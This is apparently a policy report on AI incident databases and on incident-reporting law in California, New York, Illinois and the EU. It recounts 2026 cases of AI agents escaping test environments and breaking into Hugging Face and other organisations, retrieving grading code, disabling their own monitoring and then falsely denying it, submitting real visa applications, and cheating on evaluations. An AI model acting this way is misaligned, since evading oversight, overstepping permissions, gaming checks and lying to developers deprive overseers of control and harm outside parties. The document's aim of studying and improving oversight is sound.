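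The databases overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents more than once. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three and removed duplicates and events that had caused no harm. They found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and AIM supplied the other 6,129.

### Near misses, repeats and harm to many people

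The AIID accepts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. They usually don't record a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the robot's own safeguard prevented the harm. AIAAIC's definition covers potential harm in general.

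AIM lists near misses as hazards, in the same category as much vaguer dangers. In November 2026 its hazards included a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. Counting AIM's hazards as near misses would greatly overstate how often AI nearly harms people.

Repeated events are harder to count. AIID editors attach a later lawsuit or investigation to the original incident. They can record a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one if it involves the same system and similar causes and harms. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so its model is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search of AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 entries for 2025.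 Removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left three individual cases.

One entry can also stand for many victims. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, and not to create a record for every image or target. A wrongful arrest and Grok's millions of sexualised images could therefore each be one incident. In the same search, the AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, but a language model estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. The estimate was so high because two of the entries summarised figures for large numbers of users or chatbots.

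### Six filters between a harm and a database

*A pragmatic classification framework* describes six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, an incident that Allmendinger and colleagues use as an example. The table compares this incident with the CV tool's bias.

| Filter | What has to happen | Gemini's message | The CV tool's bias |
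|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The student read the message | It is clear only in pooled figures |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A chatbot plainly wrote it | Applicants may blame their CV or the recruiter |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The conversation is text | The supplier has scores, but perhaps not applicants' sex |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The student can publish it | The supplier and employers can keep it to themselves |
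| Capture | A database picks up the report | It is a shocking story in English | It may get one article in the trade press |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It fits if the message did harm | A study of pass rates alone doesn't fit the AIID's |

Losses compound across the six filters, even if few cases fail at any one of them. If nine in ten cases got through each filter, about 53% would reach the database, and if only half got through each, fewer than 2% would.

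Many cases never reach the databases because the companies involved seldom disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings in which American-listed companies must tell investors about important risks. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. These filings are a demanding test of disclosure, since companies have to mention only what would matter to an investor. But bias data can stay private even when someone sues for it, as Workday's did.

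Atherton and McGregor tell editors applying the scope filter to classify a statistical disparity as an "issue", not an incident, until someone can identify the underlying events. If researchers pooled the figures from all forty employers and published the six-point gap, they would have strong evidence of harm, but editors would probably not record an incident. But if one rejected woman sued, alleging that the tool had discriminated against her and other women at a named employer, editors could record an incident before anyone had tested the claim, because they would have an identifiable group and a set of decisions.

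Customers' complaints of bias in the Apple Card could have met the same test, although the regulator later found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Editors are supposed to revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines its central premise. Until they do, the database can count an unfounded complaint as an incident but not a sound study.

Editors exclude general findings about rates because including them would make a database of events hard to use. They can also handle a missing start date more easily than the AI Act can, because no deadline depends on the date they record. For a continuing harm, they use the date of the earliest documented discriminatory decision or, if there is none, the date of a lawsuit or news report. An approximate date does little damage to the record.

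Journalists and contributors add their own biases. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations or in routine administration may be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents in the same three databases that involved children, similarly concluded that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may be missing. All its accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from children.

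### What share of entries concern rights

The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that its editors haven't applied any of them to every incident. The database therefore has no official figure for rights violations. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with company filings, 203, or 11%, were what they call representational harms, meaning discrimination or toxic content that affected a group or society as a whole. That count leaves out economic harm, so it wouldn't include the women the CV tool rejected.

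A broader group of 688 incidents, 36% of the 1,901, covers discrimination, toxic content, privacy, employment and unsafe reliance on AI. Some of these have little to do with rights, such as cases of drivers who trusted driver-assistance software too much. Surveillance, which does concern rights, is in a separate category with disinformation. The share of incidents that concern rights therefore depends heavily on how researchers define the categories, and it covers only incidents that involve companies listed in the United States.

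AIM labels entries by type of harm, including "Human or fundamental rights". Of 16 consecutive entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, four had that label. Two described actual privacy breaches, one of them an employee's upload of 189 people's photographs to ChatGPT. The other two were hazards: worries about Chinese port technology, and a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a proposed law on automated reviews of disability decisions. None of the four described discrimination that had already occurred, though sixteen entries are far too few for an estimate.

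Even a perfect count of entries wouldn't give the share of AI harms that are rights violations. Suppose AI causes 1,000 hidden rights violations and 100 shocking chatbot failures, and 1% of the violations and 50% of the failures reach a database. The database would then hold 10 rights cases and 50 chatbot cases, so rights violations would be 17% of the entries but 91% of the harms.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

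The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. This rise could have happened whether harms per use of AI fell or increased. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22%. If use didn't grow and the share recorded halved because journalists had stopped treating such failures as news, harms per use roughly tripled.

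*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how to insure AI agents, describes two distortions in incident reporting. Public interest in AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper says the second effect is probably much larger. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing the relative coverage of 14 themes, including privacy and child safety. This comparison shows which harms get media attention, but those may not be the harms that are spreading.

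The search for self-harm cases shows how much the number of entries can differ from the risk. Matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then used OpenAI's published figures and data on user numbers and web traffic to estimate the actual numbers in the United States. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half, from 60% to 33%.

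These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. The researchers put a 59% probability on their conclusion that more people were exposed but each conversation was less dangerous. They could attempt the calculation only because OpenAI had published figures on use and on its models' responses. A similar calculation for hiring tools would require equivalent figures from their suppliers.

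### Whether people classify the same incident alike

Counts by category also depend on who sorts the incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged the same five incidents, and on average the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

Allmendinger and colleagues got better agreement using a written codebook and two language models. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but 0.76 to 0.83 on who suffered the harm and 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. Both models came from Anthropic and may make some of the same mistakes, although the main one also agreed closely with a human coder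 on 100 incidents. Even when coders agree on the labels, the labels may not suit the question. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know who was harmed and who deployed the system, and the models agreed less on those points.

Some classification schemes have no category for rights violations. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security weakness in language models. A biased hiring tool was "out of scope" because its bias isn't a security weakness. That exclusion is reasonable in a security study, but anyone who used the results to survey AI harm in general would miss hiring discrimination.

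AIM's label for an event can depend on what a few news stories emphasize, even though whether harm occurred does not. If the model first classifies an event as an incident but then classifies two of the three articles about it as describing a hazard, AIM relabels the event as a hazard.

### Why the databases still matter

Despite these faults, most countries have no better record of AI incidents than the public databases. In their survey of 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues recorded 27 reporting provisions and 78 cases where a provision was confirmed absent. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and South Africa, had no reporting provision. None of the 20 had a binding duty to report near misses.

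Many of the provisions they found would do little for rights. Eight use reporting channels built for other purposes, such as cyberattacks, financial crime or online safety, and these channels tend to keep their original criteria for what to report. Israel, however, has adapted its money-laundering channel to cover suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, and India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that call for a cyber-incident report. But biased CV screening involves no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, so it might not meet even the expanded criteria. The survey covered only rules relevant to general-purpose models, so it could have missed duties that apply to narrower kinds of AI. Schwab and colleagues also found that no provision gives any body the job of combining reports from different companies, which is how someone would discover that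 one tool had disadvantaged women at forty employers.

Public databases combine cases from different companies and countries, and anyone can read them. Reports under the AI Act will go to authorities, which have no general duty to publish them, so the databases will still be the main open record once the Act's postponed obligations apply.

A well-documented entry can show that a type of failure happens, and often how. One proven case is enough to refute a supplier's claim that no face recognition system would lead to a wrongful arrest. Such a case can also give a regulator a reason to ask other police forces that use the same system for their figures. But even a large number of entries can't show how common such arrests are or whether they are increasing, and an empty category doesn't mean that a harm is rare. *A pragmatic classification framework* treats the databases as a minimum estimate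 of total harm. This is safe for confirmed deaths but less safe for discrimination, where an entry may rest on an untested allegation.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Official decisions would bring in rights violations that journalists missed, with better evidence than a news story usually has. But they would also arrive late, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the data protection authority imposed its first fine eight years after the tax authority began using its risk model.

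## Reporting what a model did, whether or not harm followed

Official decisions reach the databases late, and some events may never reach them. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, might get around its developer's monitoring during a test. Nobody is hurt, no outsider notices, and only the developer has the logs. A conduct trigger is meant for such cases and requires the developer to report because of what the model did, whether or not harm followed.

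California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a narrow rule that makes some model conduct reportable whether or not harm followed, and the EU has something close to this in non-binding guidance. These rules were tested in 2026, when AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computers or interfered with their own developer's. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these events has clearly met the American states' definition.

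### The four parts of California's definition

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four parts:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or changing or removing them, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury";
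2. harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality;
3. loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone;
4. a frontier model that deceives its developer in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place, with two qualifiers.

One injured person is enough for parts 1 and 3. Part 2 has a much higher threshold because it involves a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

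Only part 4 can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. It first requires that the deception happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often give a model a motive and an opportunity to deceive them, to see whether it will. If they had to report every deception in these tests, the most careful developers would file the most reports. The exemption doesn't cover every evaluation. A test of hacking skill, for example, is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so a developer whose model deceived it during that test could not easily rely on the exemption.

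The second qualifier is harder to meet. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion applies again. Suppose an agent switches off a log to finish a coding task sooner and then lies about it. The developer could say this is a bad habit unrelated to mass casualties. A critic could reply that an agent willing to evade monitoring over a small task might do the same when the stakes are higher. SB 53 has no test for choosing between these views, and the developer decides first. Part 4 therefore shares some of the weakness of the AI Act's rights clause, because it depends on a contestable judgement as well as on a fact that staff can observe.

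The emphasis on actual harm was added late to the bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

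A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can receive a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

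Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries could mention conduct that falls short of a critical safety incident, much as a drug company's periodic report covers more than its urgent cases, but the developer decides what goes into the assessment.

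### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act repeats California's deception clause, including both qualifiers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) opens with the same words as California's, and Fischer and Presta describe the three states' definitions as essentially the same. The main differences are in the deadlines.

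| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ordinary report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

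When the governor signed the Illinois bill, the state's Senate Democrats described its deadlines for reporting incidents and who receives the reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says Illinois is also the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors, who might notice an incident that a company had classified as trivial.

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The developer therefore can't postpone its report by leaving an internal investigation open. Medicines regulators treat suspected reactions in a similar way.

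An earlier State Senate version of the New York bill had a broader conduct trigger. It covered a frontier model that acted on its own and not at a user's request, whether or not it deceived anyone, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version still required a judgement about risk, but it would have fitted an agent that openly broke into another company far better than the clause New York adopted.

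### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, so the duty depends on whether one of them occurred, not on what the model did. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems doesn't address Article 55. The guidance's large-scale test for rights violations therefore doesn't automatically apply to these models.

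The details are in Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. actlegal lists the deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights;
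- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

Rights infringements get the longest deadline here, while Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system two days to report a widespread one. If the CV tool's supplier had built its own language model and the bias came from that model, it could have to report the same 600 lost places under both deadlines.

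Providers then update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They have to explain the chain of events and the root cause, and include any connected patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. Commitment 9 therefore requires providers to report near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident.

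Cybersecurity breaches aren't among the four harms in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines count them as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. Treating breaches this way is the nearest thing the EU has to a conduct trigger, because the breach itself is the reason to report. The wording is ambiguous, since "cyberattacks", which appears next to the removal of model weights, could mean attacks on a developer, attacks by its model or both. It also covers only one kind of misaligned behaviour, and would leave out a model that lies to its developer about a failed task.

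### What the agents did in 2026

The best-documented case began in July with an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The agents being tested escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate, and METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another episode on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

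OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, reported it to the AI Office and published a technical report on 26 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says the report described several kinds of misaligned behaviour, including reward hacking (pursuing a high score instead of the intended task), excessive persistence and unauthorised communication. The commentary adds that safety experts found OpenAI's team had seen an earlier warning sign, abnormal communication between agents, during tests in May and let the training continue. No one had been harmed at that point, so a duty based on injury would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

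California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's veto of an earlier, broader bill. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Although the break-in fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, LAist, 2026).

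In May, OpenAI agents had also interacted with RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't reported another case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

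An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the government, then emailed a general public inbox. The government heard about the breach in September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. New York's "reasonable belief" wording addresses this kind of delay, but it would help only if the breach counted as a critical safety incident.

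Other developers had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic published its own account and gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, which is not the same as filing an incident report. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

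The last case took place inside OpenAI. On 20 October it described two recent episodes in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

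| Case | Formal report to the AI Office | California's deception clause | Cybersecurity breach, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable, but officials said the threshold wasn't met | Fits |
| RubyGems | No | No known deception of OpenAI | Fits only if the agents attacked the registry |
| German-language website | No | No known deception of OpenAI | Depends on how the agents got access |
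| Medicare portal | None known | No known deception of OpenAI | Fits, though the portal is outside the EU |
| Anthropic's three organisations | None known | No known deception of Anthropic | Fits |
| Gemini's three companies | None known | No known deception of Google | Fits |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | None known | Closest fit, but the risk is hard to show | Doubtful, because no outside system was involved |

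California's fourth part seems to describe the weakened monitoring. It happened during routine work, so the exemption for evaluations wouldn't apply. The law covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, and the agent lied after it had weakened the monitoring. A better reading is that the lie still counts, because a false denial keeps the monitoring weak for longer and so helps to subvert it. OpenAI could argue instead that the agent weakened the monitoring openly and deceived the company only about what it had done. Even if the lie counts, OpenAI would have to report the episode only if it demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and an agent that misread its instructions might not demonstrate that.

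In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the link to catastrophic risk is clearer than the deception. An unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". But the agents may have deceived OpenAI or only got past its controls. They used an unapproved message board, but an agent can break a rule without pretending to follow it. The clause requires both deception and a link to catastrophe, so it can miss an incident that is alarming because of only one of them.

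Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). It has also adopted an internal framework to speed up its reporting. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that were breached, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026).

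### Whether OpenAI owed a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the four harms listed there. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

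The simplest argument for a duty to report comes from the Commission's guidelines. If a serious cybersecurity breach is a serious incident, then compromising part of another company's infrastructure should qualify. The argument is stronger because OpenAI signed the Code and so accepted a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. A court could still hold that the Commission had added a fifth harm to the Act's list of four, and OpenAI's lawyers could then say that the company reported out of caution. A provider might instead rely on the clause on property, since rebuilding compromised servers can be expensive, but the Act doesn't specify how much damage to a computer system is serious.

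Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, because the company reported what appears to be its gravest known incident but left out RubyGems and the German-language website. That reading is defensible because the law is unclear, but it gives the AI Office the least warning. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required a report on RubyGems. That is probably too confident while nobody has settled what the agents did there.

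The other dispute is about models that a company hasn't released. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Huxiu commentary argues that together these definitions make it doubtful whether Article 55 applies to a model in internal testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have made the same objection to the AI Office's inquiry. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply before release.

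The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties of providers of the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models never released publicly may fall under the Act. Commitment 9 covers the whole life cycle too, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If a signatory ignored the commitment, the AI Office would still have to show a breach of the Act.

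The exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, because researchers need to provoke failures without reporting each one. It makes much less sense once an agent has entered the servers of another company, in this case Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the experiment. The exemption would also be harder to invoke if the model under test was a further-trained version of one already on sale. Developers' strongest models are often unreleased, so a broad exemption would remove the reporting duty where escapes could do the most damage.

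California's law avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and the report form has to record whether the incident involved internal use. The law therefore covers an escape during testing, but its threshold for reporting one is too high. The EU's threshold may be low enough if the Commission is right, but it is uncertain whether the EU's rules cover an escape at that stage.

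### Whether access to personal data would change the answer

The rights clause could also make some of these incidents reportable, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. But Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The Medicare portal held statistics, and EU law would rarely protect Australians' data on an Australian government system anyway. The clause might have applied if the agents at Hugging Face had copied the email addresses of 10,000 European users.

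Hugging Face would probably have had to notify a data protection authority, as any organisation must after a risky breach. That alone wouldn't make the incident reportable under the rights clause, because a breach isn't necessarily an infringement. OpenAI would be more likely to have committed an infringement, since its agents would have collected people's data without a legal basis. OpenAI could argue that it never decided to collect the data and so wasn't the data controller under the GDPR. A court might reject that argument because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and kept their logs, but no court seems to have ruled on the point.

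If there was an infringement, it would meet the text of the rights clause, and the draft guidance's large-scale test wouldn't clearly apply. But the clause would add little in this example, because the Commission's view on cybersecurity breaches would already call for a report, within five days instead of 15 and without a legal analysis of who controlled the data.

The clause could matter more when an agent misuses access it legitimately has. An employer might let an agent open personnel files to schedule holidays, and the agent might use staff's medical notes to rank them for redundancy. Because the agent was allowed to open the files, the incident isn't obviously a cybersecurity breach. The employer may have broken data protection and equality law without knowing it. This is misaligned behaviour as well as a rights violation, but the model's provider would learn of it only if the employer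 checked what the agent had done and reported it to the provider.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The duty to report took effect a year earlier, so it already applied when OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems in May.

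Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first formal requests for information on 29 August. The Commission asked more than 30 providers how they secure their models, allow outside evaluation and monitor models after release. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin adds that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

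By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' reports evidently didn't include the number of incidents, since the Commission had to ask for it.

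The inquiry had produced no public finding or fine by early December. The Future Society, other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' statements, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, another of Soares' interviewees, doubts that restricting a model is enough, because a provider can reply that it has already shut that model down and moved on to another.

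## Which triggers would reveal misaligned behaviour early

The AI Office began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic only after their agents had entered other organisations' computers. Whether a regulator hears sooner depends on what sets off a report. Existing laws, safety systems and databases use six triggers:

- confirmed harm, as in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident;
- suspicion that a product caused harm, as with medicines;
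- risk to people's rights, as with data breaches;
- a public allegation, which is enough for an entry in an incident database;
- a change in the rate of a harm, as with medical devices;
- model conduct, as in California's deception clause.

### Four behaviours and six triggers

Four examples of misaligned behaviour show how differently these triggers work.

- False denial: an agent deletes a failed test result at the company that developed it, and tells an engineer that it didn't.
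- Harmless overreach: an agent goes beyond its permissions, but nobody suffers.
- Gaming the checks: in 1% of its tasks, a coding model gets its work past the automatic checks without doing the job.
- Unequal treatment: an assistant gives poor answers in 5.0% of its conversations with most users, but in 5.3% of those with one ethnic group.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case of harmless overreach. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

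| Trigger | False denial | Harmless overreach | Gaming the checks | Unequal treatment | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | Only after the lie leads to damage | Never | After faulty work hurts someone | After someone proves the gap and its effects | Victims, and whoever keeps the logs |
| Suspicion | When someone links damage to the lie | Never | When a customer links a loss to the work | Rarely, because users can't see the gap | Users and customers |
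| Risk to rights | Only if the lie hides such a risk | Only if it put personal data or another right at risk | Rarely | When someone measures the gap | The developer and the organisation using the system |
| Public allegation | If an outsider catches the lie | If the other organisation goes public | When users post examples | After outsiders test the assistant | Users, researchers and journalists |
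| Change in a rate | When false denials become more common | When overreach becomes more common | At the first test that shows a rise | Only if the gap widens | The developer or an outside tester |
| Model conduct | On discovery | On discovery | On discovery, every time | Never, because no single answer stands out | The developer or the company running the agent |

Reporting on suspicion doesn't help much with these behaviours because it still requires a bad outcome, and the visa applications had none. Only a conduct trigger reliably covers a first false denial or a first harmless overreach, because each is a single act that a log can record.

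A conduct trigger can't reveal the unequal treatment. Someone in the disadvantaged group who had 100 conversations would get only 0.3 more poor answers on average. Over a million conversations with each group, the gap would be 3,000 poor answers, almost ten times its standard error, so the developer could find it by pooling conversations if it had some way of knowing users' ethnicity. A trigger based on change would also miss the gap if it had existed since launch, as it would miss the CV tool's bias.

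A report due "on discovery" may also come months after the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. *Deviant Machines* (2026) adds that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four, and that its later checks of stored logs don't cover all internal use.

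Logs are better evidence of misbehaviour than an agent's own account, so developers can't shorten the delay simply by asking their agents. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught every model it analysed trying to cheat in some tests of hacking skill. The models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

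Some agents have no developer watching them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting because anyone can run an open model on their own computer. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the first evidence would probably come from its victims.

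### Why developers can't report every instance

A duty to report each instance of misconduct is practical only if the misconduct is rare. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

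The last column below shows how many reports a million tasks would produce if agents cheated as often in ordinary use.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 628,000 |

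Customers' tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. But even if the true rates were a hundred times lower, Gemini 3.8 Flash would generate 6,280 reports per million tasks. Europe's data protection authorities together receive about 443 breach notifications a day.

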